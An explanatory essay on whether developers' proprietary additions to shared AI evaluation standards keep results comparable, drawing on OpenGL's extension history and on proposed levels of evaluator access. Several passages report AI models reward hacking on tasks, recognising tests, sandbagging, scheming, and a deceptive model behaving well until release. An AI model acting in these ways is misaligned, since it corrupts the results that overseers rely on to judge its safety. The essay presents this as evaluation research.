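# Proprietary Extensions to Shared AI Evaluation and Audit Standards

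## What shared evaluation interfaces are and what makes results comparable

In an AI evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, record what it does and score the answers. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Several bodies are now writing common specifications so that readers can compare different companies' results. Each body must decide whether a developer (the company that builds the model) may add things that the other parties never agreed to, such as its own test, a special way of giving evaluators access, or extra fields in the report. The agreed part of a standard is its core, and an addition that one party makes alone is an extension.

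In late 2026, both the specifications and the laws are still changing. A further draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026) notes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the bill lapses if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January.

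### Evaluations and audits

Definitions of "evaluation" vary in breadth. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines it as a set of tasks presented to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The narrower definition is the useful one for questions about scores. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can answer graduate-level science questions. Others measure how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm.

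An audit is a wider check of a developer's claims and practices, and it draws on evaluations, documents and interviews. Part of it is what Brundage and colleagues call verification, or confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power a developer says it used in training. If an evaluation finds that a model refuses 98% of requests for help with a weapon, an auditor would also want to know whether the tested model is the one the company sells, and whether the company follows its own rules about release. Audits are only one form of outside scrutiny. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, describes proposals for private bodies that certify models, a single testing organisation, a government office that approves models before release, and outsiders who work inside the companies.

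Developers run many of the evaluations themselves, and outside evaluators run others. Anthropic, for example, works with the nonprofit METR, with SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture. Brundage and colleagues report that two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. They also describe a trade-off between developers, who can see everything but have an interest in the result, and outsiders, who may have no such interest but often lack the access they need.

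The readers of the results are a more varied group that includes users, insurers, investors and policymakers. NIST adds business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build models into other products. Few of these readers can repeat a test, so they must rely on the number and the report's description of how it was produced.

### Four layers of an evaluation interface

An evaluation interface is the agreed way for an evaluator to access a model, run tests on it, and record and report the results. It has four layers, and a developer could add its own extensions to any of them.

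The bottom layer is access to the model and to information about it. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The evaluator and the developer are the same in both cases, but the wider access lets METR check things that a reader of one document has to take on trust.

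The layer above access is the test setup, which includes the tasks, the scoring, the budget of time or computation, and the harness. A harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control logic that a model uses to carry out a task. The harness matters most when a task takes many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions. A model may finish a task with this harness that it never completes with a simpler one.

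The results record is whatever the evaluator writes down. NAAIMES asks for the model version, the provider that served it, the exact version of the test code, the settings and full logs. Popular testing tools store results in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common schema into which users can translate them, so that scores from leaderboards and local runs end up in the same kind of file.

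The top layer is the safety claim, which someone bases on the scores. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Anthropic, says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests someone built. Any weakness in the lower layers also weakens the claim. For example, if the record omits the harness, a reader can't tell whether the model or the harness improved.

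### Comparability

Two results are comparable when any difference between them reflects a difference between the systems and not in how the systems were measured.

Suppose model A scores 70 in its developer's own setup, a, and model B scores 60 in its developer's own setup, b. Write S(A, a) for the score of model A in setup a. The published gap is 10 points, and it splits like this:

S(A, a) − S(B, b) = [S(A, a) − S(B, a)] + [S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

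Suppose model A scores 70 in setup a, and model B scores 60 in setup b but 68 in setup a. The models account for 2 points of the 10-point gap between A's 70 and B's 60, which is S(A, a) − S(B, a), because both ran in setup a. The other 8 points, S(B, a) − S(B, b), come from the setups, because the model stayed the same.

Proprietary additions can make that extra run impossible for outsiders. If only A's developer can use setup a, nobody else can obtain the 68, and readers cannot tell how much of the 10-point difference comes from the model and how much from the setup. Either could account for all of it, and B might even have beaten A with the same setup.

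The simplest way to make results comparable is to use a common-setup result, a score obtained with the same tasks, harness, budget and scoring for every developer. A score from a harness, budget or test chosen for one developer's model is an own-setup result. METR's estimates of "time horizon" are close to common-setup results. They measure the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human would need. METR uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a few reusable harnesses for each batch of estimates it reports together. OpenAI recounts that when METR enlarged the task set and changed its testing software, it announced the change and retested models in the new setup.

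A common setup also has a drawback. It may suit one model better than another, and then S(A, c) − S(B, c) depends on which setup c the parties chose. This is a problem of elicitation, the effort made during a test to draw out a model's strongest performance. A prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. For this reason, NAAIMES separates the scoring of answers from their production. Scoring should be the same for every model, but how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

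Results are comparable only if evaluators use the same rule for what counts as a success. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the intended work. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, even though the model and its answers had not changed. If one evaluator had counted reward hacking as success for one company's model and another had not for a rival's, the results would not have been comparable.

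### Three uses of a result

How much sameness a reader needs depends on what the reader wants to do with the number.

Ranking developers is the most demanding use of evaluation results. A government department choosing between two suppliers needs to know that the gap between their scores comes from the models and not from differences in testing. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) lists large-scale purchasing among the decisions that would benefit from comparable results, and describes current testing as fragmented. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses that the evaluator picks beforehand. A result from a developer's own setup cannot support a ranking unless someone can run the rival's model in the same setup.

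Checking one developer against a fixed threshold doesn't require knowing which harness its competitors used. For example, a company might promise extra protection for any model that can complete half of a set of simulated break-ins. To check that promise, a regulator must keep the tasks, the scoring and the 50% threshold fixed, but should use whichever harness gets the best performance from that model, within the means of a realistic attacker.

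Errors from the choice of harness mostly understate what a model can do. If the model completes 45% of the break-ins in a plain harness and 60% in a better one, the plain harness gives false reassurance. One credible setup that scores above the threshold is enough to show that the model can reach it, but a score below the threshold might still rise above it in a stronger setup. OpenAI calls an avoidably weak setup a measurement failure. The playbook says that if performance is still rising after the evaluator has done all that is feasible, the report should present the score as a lower bound. A developer's own harness can help with this check, since the developer's staff may know best how to get work out of the model. Tests of safeguards (the filters, monitors and refusals that stop a model from giving dangerous help) should likewise use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could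 mount.

Comparing one developer's models over time requires only that the developer's own tests stay consistent, so even a wholly private test can serve. Anthropic has one for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews transcripts of test conversations, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence of awareness connects to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

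If the method stayed the same, those four figures show a rise across Anthropic's models. They can't be used to rank Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, whose models have no score on this test. Cheema also complains that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure make it unclear even how common awareness is.

The rise also weakens other comparisons over time. A newer model may do better on an unchanged safety test because it recognises the test more often, without behaving any better elsewhere. Comparing a developer's models over time requires an identical setup, but that is not always enough.

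### A test that only one developer can run

An invented case illustrates the question of what readers can conclude from a proprietary extension. The agreed test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and the pass mark is 5% or less. Developer A's model complies with 4% and developer B's with 3%, so both pass. Developer A then reports a second result, 1%, from a test that relies on its own tools for reading the model's internal states. Nobody else can run this second test.

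Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any evaluation what the evaluators actually measured and what claims that supports. The agreed test supports the claim that A passed and, if one percentage point is more than noise, that B did slightly better. The private test changes neither conclusion, because B has no score on it to compare with A's 1% and no one has agreed on a pass mark for it. The drop from 4% to 1% doesn't show that anything improved, because the two numbers come from different tests. If A's previous model scored 3% on the same private test, that is some evidence that A's models improved, provided that A did not change the test in between.

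A's choice of which results to publish also matters. Suppose A ran five private tests, all equally good and equally noisy, and published only the best result. Through luck alone, that figure would overstate the model's performance by a little more than one standard error on average. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, so a reader usually cannot correct for this selection. An unfavourable private result deserves more trust. If A's own test had shown the model complying with 20% of harmful requests, A would have had little reason to invent that result, and the pass on the agreed test would look doubtful.

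A still has reason to share its private test. An agreed test can become so easy that all the leading models score alike, and a test that looks inside the model may detect something that no common test can. The harder problem is how to include such a result without readers mistaking it for one from a common test. Competing graphics companies faced a similar problem with OpenGL, a standard with an agreed core to which any company could add extensions without the others' consent. OpenGL has a long record to examine, though no published proposal for AI evaluation appears to use it as a precedent.

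## How OpenGL combines an agreed core with vendor extensions

OpenGL is an application programming interface (API), a published list of functions that a program can call, with a description of what each must do. A game calls these functions to draw a scene. The driver, software from the graphics card's maker, translates the calls into instructions for that card. Competing card makers write their own drivers, but a game written for OpenGL should run on all of their cards.

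Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, released OpenGL 1.0 in June 1992. The company already had an interface called IRIS GL, but *History of OpenGL* describes it as unsuitable for wider adoption because it lacked a formal specification and conformance tests. A conformance test determines whether an implementation may claim to follow the standard. Mark Segal and Kurt Akeley wrote the OpenGL specification so that other companies could implement the interface on their own hardware.

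### The Architecture Review Board

The OpenGL Architecture Review Board (ARB), a group of competing companies, controlled the core. Ho (1995), in *OpenGL Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, lists its seven members at the time: Digital Equipment, Evans & Sutherland, IBM, Intel, Intergraph, Microsoft and Silicon Graphics. Each had one vote, and any of them could present a proposal. No member had a veto, according to the ARB's 1994 page. The members approved changes to the specification, new releases and the conformance testing, but a company could create its own extension without their approval.

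Silicon Graphics had only one of the seven votes, but it had extra influence because it nominated new members under the by-laws and licensed the trademark. According to Ho, a licence to distribute OpenGL commercially usually cost $25,000, or $100,000 with a sample implementation, plus $5 per copy. Programmers who only wrote applications needed no licence.

Enforcement relied on the trademark. A company had to run and pass the conformance tests before it could call its product OpenGL. If the product failed, the company could still sell it under another name, because Silicon Graphics let anyone write a library with the same functions as long as they didn't use the OpenGL name or claim to conform. Mesa, a free library by Brian Paul, was available on those terms in 1995.

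In 2006 the board voted to hand OpenGL to the Khronos Group, an industry consortium. Digital Production's *SIGGRAPH* (2006) puts Khronos's membership at more than 100 companies and lists the rival card makers ATI and Nvidia among those that set its goals. Khronos continued to tie use of the OpenGL name to the tests. Its trademark guidelines require a company to sign an agreement and pay a fee for each version of a specification that it wants to ship under the name. The agreement also includes an optional exchange of patent licences, which lowers the risk that one adopter sues another over technology needed to implement the standard.

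Khronos later released the conformance tests as open source. Architosh's *Khronos places OpenGL and OpenGL ES conformance tests into open source* (2017) quotes Tobias Hector, who chaired one of the working groups, as hoping that outside programmers would help improve them. Anyone can now run the tests, but they still need Khronos's permission to use the OpenGL name.

### How a company adds an extension

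If a graphics card maker builds a feature that the current version of OpenGL has no function for, it can wait for the next version or write an extension.

An extension starts as a document that lists edits to the core specification. Khronos' *OpenGL Extension* compares it to a diff file, which is useless without the text it edits. A programmer who knows the core has to learn only the differences. The authors name the version of the core they are editing, then list the new functions and constants, the passages to add, remove or change in each chapter, and the errors that can result. If the extension behaves differently when another extension is present, they describe that too. They also include a plain-language overview, which is not binding, and a list of design questions with the answers they settled on.

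An extension's name shows where it comes from. GL_NV means Nvidia and GL_APPLE means Apple, and the new functions and constants end in the same company letters, so anyone reading the program can see which lines depend on one company. Silicon Graphics and Nvidia also had separate prefixes, SGIX and NVX, for experimental features. Khronos advises against using these features in finished products because the vendor may remove them.

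The document then goes into a public registry, which the board maintained and Khronos now runs. It has 196 numbered entries for extensions the consortium has approved and at least 456 for the rest. Those figures overstate the number of separate features, since the same feature may appear first under a company's prefix and later under a shared one. Many entries are obsolete, and Khronos keeps them for completeness. Anyone can develop an extension. GREMEDY_string_marker, from the company Graphic Remedy, began as a private feature and was later added to the registry.

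The last step happens on the user's computer, where a program checks which extensions the driver supports. If the extension it needs is available, the program loads the new functions and uses them. Otherwise it draws the same thing another way or leaves the effect out. The programmer has to write this fallback, which accounts for much of the extra work the system creates.

An extension can have any of three levels of support before it becomes part of the core:

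| Status | Example | Who has agreed to it | Must a conforming driver support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor extension | NV_mesh_shader | One company | No |
| EXT extension | EXT_mesh_shader | Open to any company | No |
| ARB extension | ARB_multitexture | The board | No, but programmers can expect wide support |
| Core | Multitexture, from version 1.3 | The board | Yes |

### Promotion

Promotion turns one company's extension into a shared one and then into part of the core. Khronos describes the most common path as EXT, then ARB, then core, but the version history doesn't always follow it. *History of OpenGL* lists Nvidia's NV_blend_square as the direct source of a feature in version 1.4, and its NV_primitive_restart as the direct source of one in version 3.1. Version 2.0's separate stencil feature came from two extensions, one of them ATI's.

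Khronos gives multitexture as an example of a proprietary extension that proved valuable. It lets a program put several images on a surface together, such as a brick pattern and a layer of shadow. The ARB category dates from version 1.2.1, in 1998, and multitexture is number 1 on the registry's list of ARB extensions. Multitexture entered the core with version 1.3 in 2001. The function glActiveTextureARB became glActiveTexture, and every conforming driver for that version had to provide it.

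Even a change of name as small as that one makes work for the people who write applications. Leech (1999), in *Promoting OpenGL Extensions*, therefore starts by asking whether promotion is necessary at all. If the existing interface is good enough, a second company can support it under the first company's prefix. Leech sets three conditions for this:

- The original vendor agrees to freeze the extension's definition.
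- The second company ships behaviour identical to what the original vendor ships.
- The second company clears the matter with the original vendor before shipping anything.

The condition about behaviour protects the programmer. A program that finds an extension name beginning with NV_ in the driver's list will use the feature as Nvidia documented it. If another company's version differs slightly, the program draws the wrong picture and cannot detect why. Leech calls this a great disservice to software companies and to OpenGL in general. The requirement to get clearance first gives the original vendor some control over whether a rival may adopt its feature. Khronos describes adoption under another company's prefix as very rare, although AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, widely supports Nvidia's NV_texture_barrier.

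If the companies do want a shared name and the extension's behaviour stays the same, Leech tells them to offer the old and new names side by side so that existing programs keep working. If the behaviour changes, they must treat the old and new versions as different extensions, and the driver has to identify which one a program is calling.

Extensions often changed in behaviour when they were promoted to the core. OpenGL 2.0 introduced a language for writing shaders, small programs that run on the graphics card and compute things like the colour of each pixel. The board had already approved extensions for this, and it modified them heavily before adding them to the core. Under the standard, later drivers were expected to keep supporting the promoted extensions, so existing programs could still use them, but programmers who wanted to move to the core version had to revise their code. From version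 3.0 the standard also had "core extensions", which give older versions a feature from a newer one with exactly the same names and behaviour, so code that uses them doesn't need rewriting when it moves to the newer version.

Widely supported extensions did not always join the core quickly. Anisotropic filtering, which sharpens textures seen at a slant, is number 140 in the registry's list of vendor and EXT extensions, among entries from around the turn of the century. Khronos recommends it as useful for every version of OpenGL, but it became core only in version 4.6, in 2017. For most of that time, programmers could in practice count on drivers to support it, although a driver without it could still pass every conformance test.

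### Mesh shaders

A mesh shader generates the small shapes that make up a scene directly on the graphics card, replacing several older fixed steps. Nvidia was the first to offer mesh shaders in OpenGL, through its own extension. *Simple Mesh Shader using Callback Node*, a demonstration for the Panda3D game engine, warns readers that it will run only on an Nvidia card. Another user asked whether it would run on a Mac and was told it would not.

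The cross-vendor version appeared first in Vulkan, Khronos's newer graphics interface. *VK_EXT_mesh_shader* (Khronos, 2022) credits at least nine contributors from Nvidia, along with staff from Intel, Arm and the games company Valve. Nvidia, which originated the feature, thus helped to write its shared replacement. An engineer from the consultancy Igalia reviewed the design in depth and wrote thousands of conformance tests for it, according to the engineer's post, republished in *VK_EXT_mesh_shader finally released* (Schestowitz, 2022).

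OpenGL users waited until 2025, and this time most of the work came from AMD. pjmlp reports in *OpenGL/ES Working Group Approves GL_EXT_mesh_shader Extension* that Qiang Yu of AMD wrote the specification and the main implementation in Mesa, and Shihao Wang added test cases. The first Mesa drivers with the feature came out that November, according to Mesa's release notes (2025).

The shared extension did not immediately give programmers a single way to use mesh shaders. AMD chose to support it instead of Nvidia's version. In *GL_EXT_mesh_shader support*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, users ask the company to add it too, and one points out that AMD's driver already has it. Until Nvidia adds it, a program that needs mesh shaders on both AMD and Nvidia cards has to contain both versions. The EXT prefix means that any company may implement the feature, but the company that invented it doesn't have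 to.

Still, users of Nvidia cards had mesh shaders for years before other vendors agreed on a shared version. Without vendor extensions, those users would have had to wait, and the designers of the shared version would have had less experience to draw on.

### Doom 3 and the two rival cards

The effect on comparison is clearest in a case from January 2003, when John Carmack, the lead programmer of Doom 3, was testing the game on two competing graphics cards, Nvidia's NV30 (sold as the GeForce FX) and ATI's R300 (sold as the Radeon 9700 Pro). The graphics hardware website Beyond3D reproduced the main part of his notes.

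Doom 3 could draw the same scene through several different "paths", or sets of OpenGL calls. The NV30 could run five of them and the R300 three. Both cards could run ARB2, which relied on extensions that the board had approved, and the NV30 also had its own path, which used Nvidia's extensions. The R300 was about twice as fast as the NV30 on ARB2, but the NV30 was slightly faster in most scenes when each card ran the path that Carmack thought best for it.

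Carmack gave no exact frame rates, but invented numbers that fit his description show how the reversal works. Let the R300 score 100 on ARB2, and let the NV30 score 104 on its own path and 52 on ARB2. The NV30's lead of 4 points then splits into a setup part and a card part:

104 − 100 = (104 − 52) + (52 − 100) = 52 − 48

The NV30 scores 48 points below the R300 on the common path but gains 52 from its special path. Someone who saw only the final figures, 104 and 100, would conclude that the cards were nearly equal. These two effects can be separated only because the NV30 could also run the common path. Nobody could test the R300 on Nvidia's path because ATI's driver did not support the extensions.

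The reversal was mainly due to numerical precision, the number of digits a card keeps when it calculates a colour. *ATI Nvidia by John Carmack* explains that Nvidia's card could work with 12-bit whole numbers or with 16-bit or 32-bit fractional ones, whereas ATI's always used 24 bits. The common extension assumed 32 bits, so on ARB2 Nvidia's card calculated at 32 bits while ATI's used 24. On its own path, Nvidia's card could drop to 16. Carmack concluded that no mode allowed an exact comparison, so the ARB2 result can't simply be taken as the true ranking.

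Readers of the notes immediately argued about this. In the forum thread *Carmack's comments on NV30 vs R300, DOOM developments*, a user called Hellbinder complained that Nvidia's card won by doing less precise work, and that ATI's was therefore the better card. Another member replied that 16 bits were enough for most of the calculations. They disagreed about what a test should hold constant. Lower precision is a cheat if the test is meant to show which card does a fixed amount of arithmetic faster, but a player who can't see the difference on the screen cares only about speed. The common path didn't settle the disagreement, because the cards could do different work while following the same instructions.

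Carmack was willing to give up vendor extensions for a shared one. In the same notes he reports that he had dropped the two vendor-specific extensions for vertex programs, the shaders that position the corners of shapes, in favour of the ARB version. He called the process of agreeing on it "pretty drawn out and arduous" but judged the result plainly better than either extension it replaced. Both companies supported the change. The agreement did not stop vendors from competing on later features, though. In *NV30 Extensions*, a programmer who had welcomed a vertex program extension that everyone would implement complains that Nvidia has released a new one of its own.

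The game no longer had the special NV30 path when it came out in 2004. In an interview after the release, Beyond3D lists the remaining choices as arb, nv10, nv20, r200 and arb2. Older cards kept their own paths, but the two rivals of 2003 now used the same one.

Removing the path did not make the comparison clean. Crusher, a member of a Portuguese hardware forum, posted an email signed by Carmack which says that Nvidia's driver probably recognised Doom's shaders and replaced them with faster ones, because harmless changes to a shader made the speed fall back to its old level. This account rests on a forum copy of the email and on Carmack's inference from the card's behaviour. If he was right, the vendor-specific code had moved from the game, where he could select it by name, into the driver, where nobody outside Nvidia could see it.

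Carmack's view of the practice depended on how it affected him. In an earlier dispute over drivers that recognised the game Quake 3, Shacknews' *The Carmack Speaks* quotes him as calling any automatic optimisation based on a benchmark's name wrong. A benchmark is meant to indicate how similar programs will run, and a driver tuned to one title makes it useless for that. He did not complain about the practice with Doom 3, because he had one fewer path to maintain and Nvidia was putting its effort into the common standard. Both positions are reasonable, but the first is more useful to someone choosing a card for other games. By Carmack's account, the R300 generally ran an ordinary, untuned shader faster than the early NV30 cards did.

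This case is useful for AI evaluation because the vendor's path had a name and Carmack, who was testing the game before its release, could switch it off. He could test the same card with the vendor's setup and with the common one, and see how much the results differed. A ban on declared additions would not have prevented the hidden substitution he suspected.

### Early access against extra code

In his 2003 notes, Carmack also compares OpenGL with Direct3D, a rival interface whose features Microsoft planned centrally. Vendor extensions give programmers immediate access to new hardware, but a period of "squabbling" follows before a standard settles. Central planning makes programmers' lives easier because everyone must support the same things, but hardware and software releases may fall out of sync, and one bad decision can hold back the entire industry. Carmack still wrote for OpenGL, but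 he had attended Microsoft's graphics summit three years in a row to argue against bad ideas in Direct3D.

Extensions did not burden everyone equally. A card maker that wrote one could advertise the feature at once, but each studio that wanted it had to write and test another path, then maintain it for as long as people owned the card. A large studio could afford several paths, while a hobbyist was more likely to write for one make of card, as in the Panda3D demonstration. Promotion eventually removed some of this work, but early adopters had already done it.

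Multitexture and mesh shaders are well known because they succeeded, so they are limited evidence for the value of extensions in general. The registry also contains many extensions that never spread, and each took time to write and document. No one appears to have measured whether programmers gained more from early features than they lost in duplicate code, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because there is no version of OpenGL without extensions to compare with.

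### After the last core version

Khronos released OpenGL 4.6 in July 2017 and has published no new core version since. It moved its effort to Vulkan, released in 2016. In 2018 Apple told developers to stop using OpenGL on its systems and move to Metal, an interface it alone controls. The right to add extensions was not enough to keep Apple, which made its own operating system and could require programmers to follow it.

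New OpenGL extensions still appear, although development of the core has stopped. The mesh shader extension, EXT_mesh_shader, dates from 2025, and Phoronix's *OpenGL lands new extension to benefit Wine* (2026) reports another, to help older Windows programs run on Linux. But however many companies adopt EXT_mesh_shader, it cannot become mandatory for conforming drivers unless Khronos publishes a version 4.7. That would require companies that still want to negotiate a new version, whereas a registry needs little more than someone to accept the entries.

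Vulkan kept the prefixes and the public registry but changed some of the rules, including those on optional core features. OpenGL had such features as early as version 1.2, with its imaging subset, and the first versions of Vulkan had them too. They make a version number less informative, because two drivers can conform to the same version and still support different features. According to an announcement posted at TechPowerUp, Khronos made nothing it added in Vulkan 1.3 optional. Companies can still choose whether to support an extension.

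The same announcement introduced the Vulkan Roadmap, a list of extensions meant to form a common baseline in particular markets. The list sits between the required core and the extensions each vendor is free to choose. A cheap phone chip can conform to Vulkan without the listed features, while a programmer writing for powerful desktop cards can rely on those features without checking for each one.

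Tests now accompany extensions as well as the core. Mesa's *Developing Extensions* requires conformance tests for any extension with the project's own prefix, and a complete implementation that passes them before release. It describes such tests as the rule for all other extensions. This deals with the problem that worried Leech in 1999, because a second company can run the same tests instead of judging for itself whether its behaviour is identical to the first company's.

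Mesa also describes two ways of developing an extension. Employees of Khronos members can work inside the consortium under a non-disclosure agreement, which leaves hardware companies freer to take part in the review. Anyone can instead work in public, where open-source programmers can join in but hardware companies are much less likely to comment. Mesa recommends the confidential process for anything that exposes hardware details, because the people who know whether a design will work on a rival's chip can often speak only in private.

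### OpenGL SC

Khronos publishes OpenGL SC ("safety critical") for systems such as aircraft displays, where a graphics error can do more harm than in a game. *OpenGL SC 2.0* mainly requires the system to be deterministic, so that the same starting state always leads to the same output, and fully testable. The specification is meant for products that must meet the strictest level of the American and European rules for aircraft software. *OpenGL SC 2.0 for shader programmable safety critical graphics released by Khronos* (McHale, 2016) also lists car safety systems among its uses.

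Khronos designed SC 2.0 mainly by removing everything it considered non-essential, to keep the code small and avoid unnecessary certification costs. The clearest example is the shader compiler. In ordinary OpenGL, a running program can give the driver the text of a shader, and the driver translates it on the spot. *OpenGL SC* (Harmer, 2017) lists functions that this requires, including glCreateShader and glCompileShader, as removed in SC 2.0. Developers must instead translate their shaders before the product ships. The certifier can then examine the exact code that will run in the aircraft, because there is no compiler on board that might produce something different.

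Khronos kept extensions but decided the status of particular ones in advance. For version 1.0, which was based on an edition of OpenGL for small devices, Khronos' *OpenGL SC* makes one extension part of the core and another, EXT_paletted_texture, mandatory. A third, EXT_shared_texture_palette, is optional and has limitations. The two palette extensions separate an image from its table of colours, so that a cockpit map can change its colours quickly without a new image. Khronos calls them critical to most two-dimensional map displays in aircraft. Desktop OpenGL never took EXT_paletted_texture into its core, so the extension remained optional there.

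Khronos also restored an old drawing method in SC 1.0 to help certifiers. The program lists the points of a shape one by one between a "begin" and an "end", which keeps the instructions and data together and lets a certifying authority understand more clearly what the program does. The edition that SC 1.0 started from had dropped this method, though most two-dimensional safety-critical applications relied on it.

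These choices make SC 2.0 incompatible with SC 1.0, so a company with a certified display can't simply move it to the newer version. The later Vulkan SC follows the same approach. According to Phoronix's *Vulkan Ready To Take On Safety-Critical Market With Vulkan SC 1.0*, developers prepare all the drawing steps before the product runs and can work out beforehand how much memory they will use. Embedded Computing Design's *Khronos Releases Vulkan SC 1.0 Open Standard for Safety-Critical Accelerated Graphics* adds that Khronos removed parameters that drivers ignore and behaviour that the ordinary specification leaves undefined.

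On a desktop, an extension that a game never calls has almost no effect on the player. In an aircraft, the maker must test the extra code and explain it to the certifier, whether or not the display uses it. Khronos gave this extra work as its reason for cutting functions from the core, and the same reasoning applies to a vendor's additions. OpenGL could therefore tolerate extensions easily partly because mistakes did little harm, which matters when the product being tested is an AI model and the result supports a claim about safety.

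## Access to the model: what developers offer beyond a common minimum

Any access a developer grants an AI evaluator beyond an agreed minimum is an extension, and its value depends on what it lets the evaluator find out. Evaluators have to negotiate for access, whereas an OpenGL program can check which extensions a driver supports and use any of them. The developer decides what the evaluator may see, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish afterwards. One evaluator may therefore test a model through an ordinary customer account while another works inside the developer's offices.

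### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, the simplest kind, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. An evaluator who can test only the public version may not see what the model could do without its safeguards, and request limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that tests after release come too late to influence the decision to release. Even this access is at the company's discretion. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which draws on a review of seven companies' policies, notes that a company can restrict a researcher's account.

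Black-box tests before release solve the timing problem, but rare behaviour is still hard to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who tries the prompt 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), while a product with millions of users could produce it regularly. Log-probabilities help because they show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or word fragment. An evaluator can combine them to calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear.

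A model without safeguards lets evaluators tell whether the ordinary model can't answer or is refusing to. Developers call one type a "helpful-only" model because it answers any request, even a harmful one. If the ordinary model fails a question about a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing to share it, and the helpful-only version shows which. OpenAI gave such a model to a panel of biologists and other specialists, who tried their own scenarios and rated how much its guidance would help an expert or a novice. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* gives another reason to want this version: if evaluators with deeper access than users can't get dangerous help from a model, users probably can't either.

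Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. They can reveal sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend), even when the final answer shows no sign of either.

Fine-tuning, or further training on data the evaluator chooses, can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of the most a model could do. That estimate matters most if customers can fine-tune the model or if someone might steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

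Activations are the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer. An evaluator can train a small detector, called a probe, to look for patterns in them that tend to accompany lying, or can alter them to see whether hidden behaviour emerges. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for scheming, argues that evaluators need this kind of access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. An evaluator that holds the weights can do all of this work on its own machines and repeat it later. The developer can also allow most of it through a controlled interface, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

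A developer's internal documents help an evaluator interpret the results. When METR tested an OpenAI model, the company attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own, which METR had to take on trust. Full reports and transcripts would let an evaluator check such a claim. Charnock and colleagues mention Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had low rates of deception in Apollo's tests. Apollo worried that the model might have recognised the tests. Transcripts of the developer's own evaluations could help settle such a question.

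### The proposed access levels

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, but it describes three standards that could count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
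|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Queries, versions from during training, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal results, how safeguards work and perform | Tool settings, detailed evaluation methods | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, harness design |
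| Time | At least 20 business days | No more | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

These levels are the researchers' reading of the Code, and they warn that meeting one of its standards may not be enough to comply. They consider AL2 clearly achievable because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. AL3 was more speculative in January 2026, when no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access (full access to a model's internals) on a closed model.

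If AL1 is the core, fine-tuning, activations and internal transcripts are extensions. The Code defines best practice as what model providers generally accept, so if enough companies let evaluators fine-tune their models, fine-tuning could move from AL2 to AL1. That would benefit evaluators, but the possibility also gives a cautious developer a reason to refuse, since allowing fine-tuning for one evaluator now may help create an obligation to allow it for all of them later.

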